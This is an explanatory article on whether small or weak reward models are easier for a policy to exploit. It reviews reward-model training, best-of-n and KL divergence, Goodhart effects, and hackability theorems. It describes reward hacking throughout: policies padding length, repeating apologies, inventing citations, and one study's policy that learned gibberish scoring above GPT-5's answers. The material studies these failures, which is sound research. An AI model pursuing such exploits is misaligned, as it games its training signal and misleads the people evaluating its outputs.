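# Are smaller or weaker reward models easier for a policy to exploit?

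## What a learned objective is, and what it means to exploit one

Many qualities that people want from a language model, such as helpfulness or faithful summarization, have no formula. To train for such a quality, developers usually build a second model that scores outputs, then adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher. The first model is called the policy, and the second is called the objective model, a term that covers reward models, AI judges and verifiers. The objective model's score is a proxy score, which stands in for the true score, or how good the output is by the standard the developers had in mind. The two scores rarely agree on every output, and training can raise the proxy score through these disagreements without improving the outputs. This is called exploitation, or reward hacking.

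Whether smaller or weaker reward models are easier to exploit matters in practice because developers often choose a small one to save money. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes using a reward model with 6 billion parameters to score policies with up to 175 billion. The smaller reward model saved a lot of computing power, and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

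### From preferences to a score

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons, in which a labeler reads a prompt and ranks two or more responses to it. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. They agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so a reward model's training data already contains a good deal of disagreement.

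To turn the pairs into a score, developers take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and attach a layer that returns a single number, r. The standard link between that number and the comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, writes as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

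Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers A. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by three points, 95%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), over the dataset. The loss is about 0.05 when the chosen response scores three points higher than the rejected one, and about 3.05 when it scores three points lower. Because the loss depends only on score differences between responses in the dataset, it doesn't directly constrain the scores of outputs unlike any of them.

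### Raising the score

The simplest way to use the score is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the policy and keeps the one that scores highest. This changes no parameters, but it amounts to a new policy because the selected outputs have a different distribution. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces outputs, the objective model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. This cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

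KL divergence measures how far either method has moved the policy from its starting point. For a given prompt, it is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y sampled from the new policy, where π(y) is the probability of y under the new policy and π₀(y) is its probability under the old one. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy concentrates on outputs that the old one seldom produced. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of this log ratio from the reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explains that one purpose of this penalty is to keep the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

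Best-of-n has a convenient formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the formula with one integral. Each possible output gets a percentile u between 0 and 1 based on its score. The percentile of a single random draw is uniformly distributed, while that of the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The divergence between the two is the integral of n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) from 0 to 1, which equals log n − (n−1)/n. With natural logarithms, best-of-4 gives 0.64, best-of-16 gives 1.84, best-of-1,000 gives 5.9, and best-of-60,000 gives only about 10.

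Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound on the true divergence. It is close to the true value when the policy is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n draws, as is normally the case for long text. For short outputs it can be far too high. If a policy can answer only yes or no, each with probability one half, the formula grows without limit as n increases, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69.

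Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with heavier optimization people's preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human judgment. Overoptimization is this later stage, where more optimization raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy does get better at earning the proxy score, but the proxy is not quite the right measure. Typical symptoms are long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, or rare tokens that the policy repeats because a quirk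 of the reward model gives them a high score.

### Four kinds of objective model

A scalar reward model, the kind described so far, returns a number on an open scale. A generative AI judge is a language model that takes instructions, a question and one or two responses, and works through them in writing before giving a verdict such as "correct" or "A is better". A discriminative verifier is also a language model, but it outputs the verdict directly. A rule-based checker is an ordinary program that compares a final answer with a reference answer, or runs submitted code against tests. Nobody trains a rule-based checker, so it is not strictly a learned objective, but it belongs in the comparison because developers train policies against it in the same way and because it is about as simple as an objective can be.

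### Four meanings of "weaker"

People who call an objective model weak may mean that it has fewer parameters, is less accurate on held-out data (examples kept out of its training), has a simpler functional form for its score, or is less capable than the policy it scores. These properties often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

A smaller verifier can be more accurate than a larger one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on mathematical answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, recognized 51% of the correct answers, and 84% of the answers it accepted were correct. A verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for the task, recognized 86% of the correct answers, and 90% of the answers it accepted were correct.

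An objective's functional form is the kind of rule that maps an output to its score, and it is separate from the objective's size and accuracy. The smallest reward model in the main experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) has 3 million parameters. That is tiny for a language model, but its score still comes from a neural network that nobody can write down as a short rule. A rule-based checker has a very simple form, and it can be extremely accurate in the answers it accepts. Huang and colleagues report that, on one strong model's answers, more than 99% of what three common mathematical checkers accepted was correct, although the same checkers rejected many correct answers in unfamiliar notation.

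Whether a reward model is less capable than the policy depends on the policy too, so it can change while the reward model stays the same. The 6-billion-parameter reward model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* scored policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Judged by size, it was stronger than the smallest policy, equal to the middle one and far weaker than the largest.

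Being easy to exploit is distinct from all four properties. Held-out accuracy comes closest, but it measures performance on outputs that were not selected for their ability to mislead the model. Huang and colleagues found that, after extra training, some verifiers were more accurate on such data but also easier to hack in reinforcement learning.

### Measuring exploitation

Under the strictest definition, a proxy reward is either hackable or not. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. They prove that when all randomized policies are allowed, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. Small and large reward models will both be hackable in this sense, so a comparison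 between them has to be about degree, which researchers measure in several ways.

One measure of exploitation is the gap between the proxy score and the true score after optimization, with both on a common scale. Gao and colleagues, who used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, treat this gap as an indication of how far the policy has exploited the proxy. Another measure is the point at which the true score peaks, usually given as a KL divergence. A later peak means the policy can be optimized further against the reward model before the true score starts to fall. Peaks are comparable only within a single optimization method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it.

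For judges that answer yes or no, researchers can also measure the false-positive rate on deliberately bad inputs, such as empty responses or garbled text. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, cites AI judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. This test needs no training run, but it can't show whether a policy would ever produce such an input. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when it depends on some property of the response and the policy can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it. If the judge's errors are random, the policy can't learn to trigger them.

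Finally, there is the true score at the end of training, which is what a developer mostly cares about. A larger gap can accompany a higher true score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training against model A raises the proxy score from 0 to 3 and the true score from 0 to 1.2, while training against model B raises them to 0.5 and 0.4. The gap is 1.8 for A and 0.1 for B, so A was exploited much more, but it also produced the better policy. Gao and colleagues saw something similar in real data. At equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning had a larger early gap than best-of-n, but it went on to reach a higher peak true score.

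The extreme case is a judge that rejects everything. No policy can exploit it, since no output earns a reward, and its false-positive rate is zero on any input whatever. It also teaches nothing. Gupta and Joshi express this with the quantity

J = 1 − FP − FN,

where FP is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts and FN the share of correct outputs that it rejects. If errors are random, J is the factor by which they shrink the learning signal. A judge that rejects everything has FP = 0 and FN = 1, hence J = 0. The mechanics are easy to follow in the group-based reinforcement learning common for such tasks, where the algorithm compares each output's reward with the average reward of other outputs for the same prompt. If all rewards are zero, every difference is zero and the parameters stay where they are. A judge that accepts everything has J = 0 too.

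Real judges lie in between. In results that Gupta and Joshi collect for MATH-500, a set of competition problems, an AI verifier had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, so its J was about 0.50. A rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, so its J was about 0.90. A low false-positive rate means little unless we also know how many good outputs the judge accepts. A high J does not rule out exploitation, because even a rare false positive can dominate once the policy learns to trigger it.

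### Two rival intuitions

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes every objective model as a lossy compression of what people want, with limited model capacity as one of the causes. This compression gives the same score to outputs that differ in value. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument that looks like one may get the same score. Optimization then drives the policy towards the fabricated argument because it is easier to produce. On this view, a smaller model draws fewer distinctions, so more bad outputs share a score with good ones and the policy has to change less before it finds one. A capable policy makes the problem worse because it can produce differences that the objective model can't detect.

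The opposing intuition is that a large judge gives a policy more to exploit. The judge can respond to almost anything in a response, including its tone, its opening phrase or a show of expertise, and the policy can learn to supply any of these. Nobody can list in advance everything the judge might respond to. A program that compares a final answer with a reference can fail in fewer ways, and its author can foresee most of them, test for them and fix them. Its usual fault is rejecting a correct answer in unexpected notation, which lowers the policy's reward but gives it nothing to exploit.

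The arguments conflict less than they seem to, because one is about capacity and the other about form. A small neural network may miss a great deal and still fail in ways that are hard to predict. Simplicity doesn't help if the objective measures the wrong thing. ROUGE, for example, is a transparent, fixed formula that scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to optimize ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their learned reward models.

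Skalse and colleagues give a small example in which a proxy can safely ignore one part of the true reward but not two. A robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and each clean room has a true value of 1. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, no choice of rooms that scores higher on the proxy has a lower true value. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the attic is worth half as much. This happens because the two rooms the proxy ignores are together worth more than the one it counts.

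## How optimization picks out errors, and how a model's capacity shapes them

A reward model can be right on average and still mislead a policy, because optimization favors high-scoring outputs, and an output can score high either because it is good or because the model overrates it. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated the item's value. The harm depends on the shape of the errors, which depends partly on the model's capacity, meaning the range of functions it can represent.

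### The best of n under random error

Suppose the true score Q of a random output is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The objective model adds an independent error E, also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The proxy score is P = Q + E, with variance 1 + s². Best-of-n keeps the output with the highest P.

Write m(n) for the expected largest of n standard normal draws. It is about 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. The winner's expected proxy score is then

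m(n) · √(1 + s²).

To get its true score, note that Q contributes a share 1/(1 + s²) of the variance of P, so an output with proxy score P has an expected true score of P/(1 + s²). Gao and colleagues derive a general version of this rule. Applied to the winner, it gives an expected true score of

m(n) / √(1 + s²).

The table shows the results for n = 100, along with how often each objective model would rank two random outputs correctly.

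| Error s | Pairs ranked correctly | Proxy score of the winner | True score of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 75% | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 65% | 5.61 | 1.12 |

As the objective model gets noisier, the highest-scoring draw has a higher predicted score but a lower true score. Reaching the same true score also takes more draws, roughly 800 with s = 1 compared with 100 with s = 0.5. If weaker reward models were only noisier, they would be easier to exploit.

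But in this model, this kind of random error only slows the rise in the true score and never reverses it. With s = 1, the true score rises from 1.09 at n = 10 to 1.77 at n = 100 and 2.29 at n = 1,000, and it keeps rising as long as m(n) does. Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall in their experiments and concluded that their reward models must have had another kind of error.

Some errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that equals the true score plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so best-of-n has nothing to exploit. This remains true if the constant differs between prompts, because best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt.

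### A bound on the winner's error

The normal distribution isn't essential to the result that errors grow slowly with search. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a weaker assumption: each candidate's error e has mean zero and satisfies

E[exp(λe)] ≤ exp(λ²v/2) for every λ.

Such errors are called sub-Gaussian. For normal errors, v is simply the variance.

Let M be the largest error among K candidates. For any positive λ, exp(λ·E[M]) is at most E[exp(λM)], because the exponential function is convex. And exp(λM) cannot exceed the sum of exp(λe) over all K candidates, since M is one of them. Together these give exp(λ·E[M]) ≤ K · exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ,

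E[M] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K). The selected candidate's error cannot exceed the largest error, so the bound also applies to it.

With v = 1 and K = 100, the bound is 3.03. It is loose in the normal example with s = 1, where the winner's expected error was 1.77, but it holds even if errors depend on quality or on one another. It also limits how much true score is lost by selecting on the proxy. The winner's proxy score is at least as high as that of the truly best candidate, so the difference in their true scores is at most the difference in their errors, which is on average no more than 2√(2v log K).

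Greater accuracy allows a much larger search. The bound depends on v · log K, so halving v allows the search to go from K candidates to K², for example from 100 to 10,000, without increasing the bound.

But v describes errors on a particular distribution of candidates. Best-of-n draws from a fixed policy, while reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy in response to earlier scores. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to this adaptive search, provided the errors stay centered and sub-Gaussian given the search's history. Once the policy has learned to use a phrase that the reward model overrates, the errors on its outputs no longer average zero, and the condition fails. A small v on held-out data is therefore weak evidence about v late in training.

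### Heavy-tailed errors

The bound also fails if enormous errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential exp(−tx) with t > 0. Power laws are the standard example. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the proxy score has a heavy tail under the starting policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

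A policy can raise its average proxy score by about c or more by producing outputs that score above a very high threshold t with probability c/t. If such outputs originally had probability p, the KL divergence from the original policy is about (c/t) · log((c/t)/p). Take c = 10 and a power law with p = 1/t³. At t = 10,000, the policy produces an extreme output once in 1,000 responses, and the KL divergence is about 0.02. At t = 1,000,000, it does so once in 100,000 responses, and the KL divergence is about 0.0003. The average score rises by at least 10 in both cases. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, raising the average by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 50.

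If the true score has a light tail, a policy that stays close to its starting point in KL divergence barely improves its true score, even when its proxy score rises sharply. A KL penalty can't reliably prevent this, because the policy can exploit the proxy with almost no increase in KL divergence.

Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for selection. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true score, an extremely high proxy score nearly always comes from a huge error. As selection gets stronger, the average true score rises at first, then falls back to that of a random output, but not below it. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, and true quality has no upper limit, the average true score keeps rising without limit.

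Even a very accurate proxy can have this problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine how well a proxy and a goal correlate among the highest-scoring options. With normally distributed errors, the correlation fades extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. With exponential errors and a goal between 0 and 1, it reaches zero, after which more selection neither helps nor hurts. With power-law errors, it can turn negative. By their rough rule, a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.99 is unsafe for selecting anything narrower than the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

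Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed scores, using one model with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 sequences from a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They also searched for high-scoring token strings. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by only about 0.02. Two models are too few to show whether size affects the tails, and a stronger search might have found worse exploits.

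The form of the score matters independently of capacity. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure. For example, a verifier that returns only 0 or 1 can never be wrong by more than 1, however small or inaccurate it is.

### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models have light tails, the fall in true score in the experiments of Gao and colleagues needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. Their example is a judge that scores very good and very bad outputs perfectly but scores mediocre ones with random error. True quality is standard normal. The error is zero for outputs with quality beyond ±1 and normal with mean 0 and variance 4 for those in between. The judge is therefore unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors have light tails.

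Selection goes wrong all the same. About 37% of outputs have a proxy score above 1, and their average true score is 0.74. About 5% have a proxy score above 3, and their average is only 0.34, because most of them are mediocre outputs that got lucky. (At far higher thresholds the average creeps up towards 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, which appears to be a slip, but either way it stays finite, whereas with independent errors it would grow without limit.)

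El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the judge's error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is thickest where quality is lowest. Selecting harder on the judge's score then favors worse and worse outputs, and the expected true score falls without limit. Summary statistics such as mean squared error would show nothing unusual about this judge.

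Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways the true score can change as best-of-n or a similar method optimizes harder against a proxy with errors: it may improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. To predict which will happen, we need to know which outputs have the errors as well as how large the errors are.

### Four types of Goodhart effect

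Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The reward model's capacity matters differently for each.

**Regressional** error arises because selecting for a noisy measure also selects for its noise, as in the best-of-n calculation. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. A model with more capacity can reduce this error by capturing variation that a smaller one must leave as noise.

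**Extremal** errors occur when optimization pushes outputs into a region where the measure no longer tracks the goal. One cause is a model that is too simple. A straight line may fit well over the range of the data because the true relationship curves only slightly there, but selection moves outputs to where the curvature matters. Another cause is a change of regime, as when wind damages an anemometer and its readings stop tracking wind speed. More capacity can fix the first problem if the data show the curvature, but it can't fix the second without data from the new regime.

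A **causal** error occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Gao and colleagues give the example of informative answers, which tend to be long. A reward model may learn to reward length, and a policy can then add length without adding information. A larger model could learn to distinguish length from information, but only from data that contain long, uninformative answers.

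In the **adversarial** case, an agent with its own goals exploits the measure. This depends mainly on what the agent can do. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see it in their experiments because their policies were too weak for such strategies.

Gao and colleagues attribute the falls they measured mostly to the extremal type. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, notes that this type is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behavior can change sharply as optimization increases. A developer may see steady improvement until the change occurs.

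### Too little capacity: omitted features and shortcuts

A model with too little capacity has to leave things out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens when an objective covers only some of what a person values. The setup has L attributes, and the person's utility increases with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so eventually one can rise only if another falls. The proxy increases with J < L of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. An optimizer then raises the proxy as far as possible.

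If this process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, and so raise the proxy.

Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four values can sum to at most 100. Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement begin at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total utility of 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, so it starts at 2. As it rises, the platform may pass through the best possible state, where all four values are 5, the proxy is 10 and total utility is 20. If the proxy keeps rising until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement end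 at about 7.07 each. The proxy and total utility are then both about 14.1, which is the proxy's highest value but less total utility than at the start.

The main theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. It gives the condition under which fully optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, if at least one ignored attribute has a low enough minimum. Loosely, the condition is that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns to each attribute, together with some technical assumptions, guarantee this.

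This result gives only limited support to large reward models. It applies to a proxy that omits one attribute as well as to one that omits fifty, so adding capacity solves the problem only if the proxy then omits nothing important. The result also assumes that optimization runs to the end. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps on an incomplete proxy raise true utility if the proxy includes the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources and the optimizer doesn't waste resources. A small reward model that has learned the main features of a good answer may therefore be adequate for a short training run.

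The competition for resources is also an assumption, and it doesn't always hold for text. A reward model that can't tell real citations from invented ones gives a policy a reason to invent them only when doing so improves something else the model rewards. For example, an invented citation can fit the argument exactly.

A reward model often replaces the features it leaves out with a shortcut, a feature that is easier to detect and usually accompanies quality. Length is the standard example. If longer answers are nearly always better in the training data, a reward model can predict preferences well by rewarding length. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments their optimized policies wrote very long answers even when a short one was preferable. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing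 apologies. The policy kept apologizing, and the training run collapsed.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes such a reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is true acceptability, s is the spurious feature and α measures how well the reward is aligned. A small α need not be harmful if s and q rise together across everything the policy might produce. But if the policy can raise s on its own, or if high s goes with low q, optimization may reduce true quality. The paper gives an example in which it does so even though the reward looks predictive on the training data.

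Limited capacity is only one reason a reward model learns a shortcut. The apologizing policy might have found the same weakness in a much larger reward model, because a model of any size can learn to score apologies highly from data in which apologetic answers usually win. A small model is more exposed to the extent that it cannot learn the better feature, such as whether an argument is valid.

### Too much capacity for the data

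A flexible model has the opposite problem, because many different functions fit its training data equally well but can assign different rewards to anything outside that data. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual reward models for robots, cites Fluri and colleagues (2025) for the general result that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimization. Regret is how far a policy's true score falls below the best achievable score.

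Suppose a reward model is exact on 99.9% of the outputs that the starting policy produces and overrates the remaining 0.1% by 10 points. Its average error is only 0.01 points, which would look excellent in a test. But a random sample of 1,000 outputs has a 63% chance of including at least one overrated output, and if true scores differ by only a few points, an overrated output will get the highest score. Reinforcement learning can go further and train the policy to produce only overrated outputs.

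A small enough average error would guarantee safety in principle. If every output has probability at least p in the test data, an average error of δ means that no single output has an error above δ/p. This bound is useful for a choice among ten options, but a particular page of text may have a probability below 10^(−100), and no achievable δ then makes δ/p small. Data from the region the policy will move into protect it, but ordinary preference data come mostly from the region where it started.

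A reward error that is small on every step can still cause a large loss if the policy can collect it repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with a terminal goal, which is what the designer wants, and an instrumental goal, which is useful only for reaching it. The proxy wrongly gives a small reward for being at the instrumental goal. Reaching the terminal goal brings a much larger reward, but the agent then spends a long time in a state with little reward before it can try again. It therefore earns more proxy reward per step by staying at the instrumental goal forever.

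Parameter count is a poor guide to whether a model has too much capacity for its data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that modern neural networks often do best when they have far more parameters than the classical theory of overfitting would advise and fit their training data perfectly. A large reward model also starts from a language model that has already learned a lot about text before it is trained on comparisons. This can help it score responses that fall between its training examples more sensibly than a small one would, but the comparisons alone don't ensure that it will.

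### A linear reward against a flexible one

The two kinds of failure are easier to compare in one example. Describe each answer by its accuracy a, between 0 and 1, and its length L in hundreds of words. Let the true score be

a + L − L²/10.

Extra length raises an answer's true score up to 500 words and lowers it beyond that. The training answers are all 100, 200 or 300 words long, and their accuracy varies at each length. For simplicity, we assume the developers observe these answers' true scores exactly.

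A linear reward fitted to these data is a + 0.6L + 0.33. It gives accuracy the correct weight but misses the curvature in the effect of length. This hardly matters within the training data, because the straight line explains 99% of the variation due to length.

A flexible reward can fit the data perfectly in infinitely many ways. The expression h(L) = (L − 1)(L − 2)(L − 3) is zero at all three training lengths, so adding any multiple of it to the true score leaves the fit unchanged. Flexible A is the true score plus 0.01·h, and flexible B is the true score minus 0.01·h. For an answer with a = 0, the scores are as follows.

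| Words | True score | Linear | Flexible A | Flexible B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 2.10 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 500 | 2.50 | 3.33 | 2.74 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 6.33 | 5.04 | −5.04 |
| 1,500 | −7.50 | 9.33 | 14.34 | −29.34 |

A policy optimized against the linear reward writes longer and longer answers. The true score improves up to 500 words and then falls, reaching −7.5 at 1,500. Flexible A leads to the same behavior. Flexible B scores long answers far too low, but this does little damage because its score peaks at about 430 words, where the true score is 2.45, close to the maximum of 2.5. No test on answers of 100, 200 or 300 words can distinguish A from B.

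The flexible class also permits exploits that the linear one excludes. Subtracting 0.01·a·h(L) from the true score again gives a perfect fit, but at 1,000 words an entirely accurate answer then scores about 4 points lower than an entirely inaccurate one. A policy writing at that length therefore earns more reward by being inaccurate. The linear reward can't do this because it gives accuracy the same weight at every length.

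A developer can therefore largely predict the linear reward's failures before training starts. Its two weights give the direction in which optimization will push, and that direction is the same everywhere. If each feature has a minimum and a maximum, the signs of the weights also determine where optimization ends, which is at maximum accuracy and maximum length. Refitting on a fresh sample of similar answers would give nearly the same line and the same exploit, whereas a flexible model might develop a different exploit each time, which matters for ensembles.

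The linear reward's failure is predictable but still harmful, since it leads all the way to −7.5, while flexible B does almost no damage. Because the failure is predictable, the developer has a chance to intervene. If the developer caps answers at 500 words, the linear reward drives the policy to exactly 500 words and full accuracy, which is the true optimum. Even with a cautious cap of 300 words, the policy loses only 0.4 points.

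That repair depends on conditions that many objectives don't meet. The features have to be few and measurable, and someone has to know roughly where more of a feature stops being good. If politeness also mattered and the reward ignored it, nobody could tell from the weights how the policy might affect politeness. The reward also has to be simple in form, which a small neural network is not.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

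Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every proxy is hackable once all randomized policies are allowed, so there is little reason to hope that a simple enough objective might be safe to optimize without limit.

A policy can be described by a list f of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its expected proxy return is a weighted sum, p·f, and its expected true return is another, r·f. If the vectors p and r point in different directions, some change d to f raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Scaling both vectors to length 1 and subtracting r from p gives one such change. Any set of policies with room to move a little in every direction contains two policies that differ by a small multiple of d, and switching from one to the other is a hack.

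The theorem still applies to the set of all policies within some margin of the best proxy score, and to the set of all nearly deterministic policies, because each set contains policies that can change slightly in any direction without leaving it.

Coarse scoring doesn't help either, even if it never ranks a worse output above a better one. Suppose a checker passes every output with quality of at least 0.5 and fails the rest. A policy that always produces quality 0.5 has a pass rate of 100% and an average quality of 0.5. A policy that produces quality 0.4 half the time and 1.0 the other half has a pass rate of 50% and an average quality of 0.7. Training that moves from the second policy to the first raises the proxy score and lowers the true one.

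A proxy can safely ignore small differences between features, but only within narrow limits. In the cleaning-robot example, suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 point for each. Any set of rooms that scores higher on this proxy is also worth more. But if the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone, even though it is worth only 2.5.

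For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists, one that isn't constant and doesn't just copy the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem: the policies' lists of visit counts must not all lie on one line. Even then, the proxy may be able to simplify the true ranking only slightly. In a world with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that a proxy could rank two policies as equal, but ranking three as equal always made it constant.

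Over a full range of policies, neither simplicity nor size makes a proxy unhackable, but accuracy affects how bad a hack can be. If the angle θ between the arrows p and r is at most 90 degrees, a change of a given size that doesn't lower the proxy return can lower the true return by at most sin θ times the worst possible loss from a change of that size. This limit is 71% of the worst loss at 45 degrees and 17% at 10 degrees. Skalse and colleagues call their definition strict, perhaps too strict, and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice.

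They conclude that safety has to come from limiting the available policies or the amount of optimization. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes the first approach and considers only two policies, the starting one and the one that is optimal for the proxy. The proxy is unhackable on this pair as long as the optimized policy is at least as good as the starting one by the true reward. Developers can check this by comparing the two policies, but a good result holds only for that pair, and further training against the same proxy could still make the policy worse.

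## Capacity and resistance to adversarial inputs

A policy can exploit an error in a reward model only if training leads the policy to outputs that trigger the error. Researchers have studied a similar search for more than a decade, in which an attacker looks for inputs that fool a classifier. Some have tested whether larger models are harder to fool.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still classify it correctly. Attackers usually compute a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input most increase the model's error, and move the input that way. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that classified handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, but with only 6.4% after a one-step attack that changed every pixel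 by a limited amount.

### The policy as an attacker

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) describes the policy in reinforcement learning as an adversary that adapts to the reward model. The policy doesn't need any aim of its own to act as one, because training reinforces whatever outputs score well. But a policy operates under different conditions from the usual attacker.

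An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute gradients, while a policy's updates depend only on the scores of outputs it has already produced. Attacks are weaker when the attacker has less information. For example, Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The network classified 50% of the images correctly under a seven-step gradient attack, and 64% when the same attack used gradients from a separately trained copy.

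A policy can learn to exploit a reward model from its scores alone. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy using only the scores of an 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of reward-model accuracy. The policy learned to produce gibberish that averaged 33.6 points in one setup and 43.8 in another, while GPT-5's answers averaged 17.5. Random tokens averaged −3.4, so the reward model didn't give high scores to all unfamiliar text.

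To get this result, Zhang and colleagues had to extend the search beyond readable text, and they removed the KL penalty. An ordinary policy starts as a language model that almost never writes gibberish. If it produces some output with probability 10^(−30), that output won't turn up in a million samples, so training can't reinforce it directly, however high its score. The policy can reach it only gradually, through steps that each score a little better than the last.

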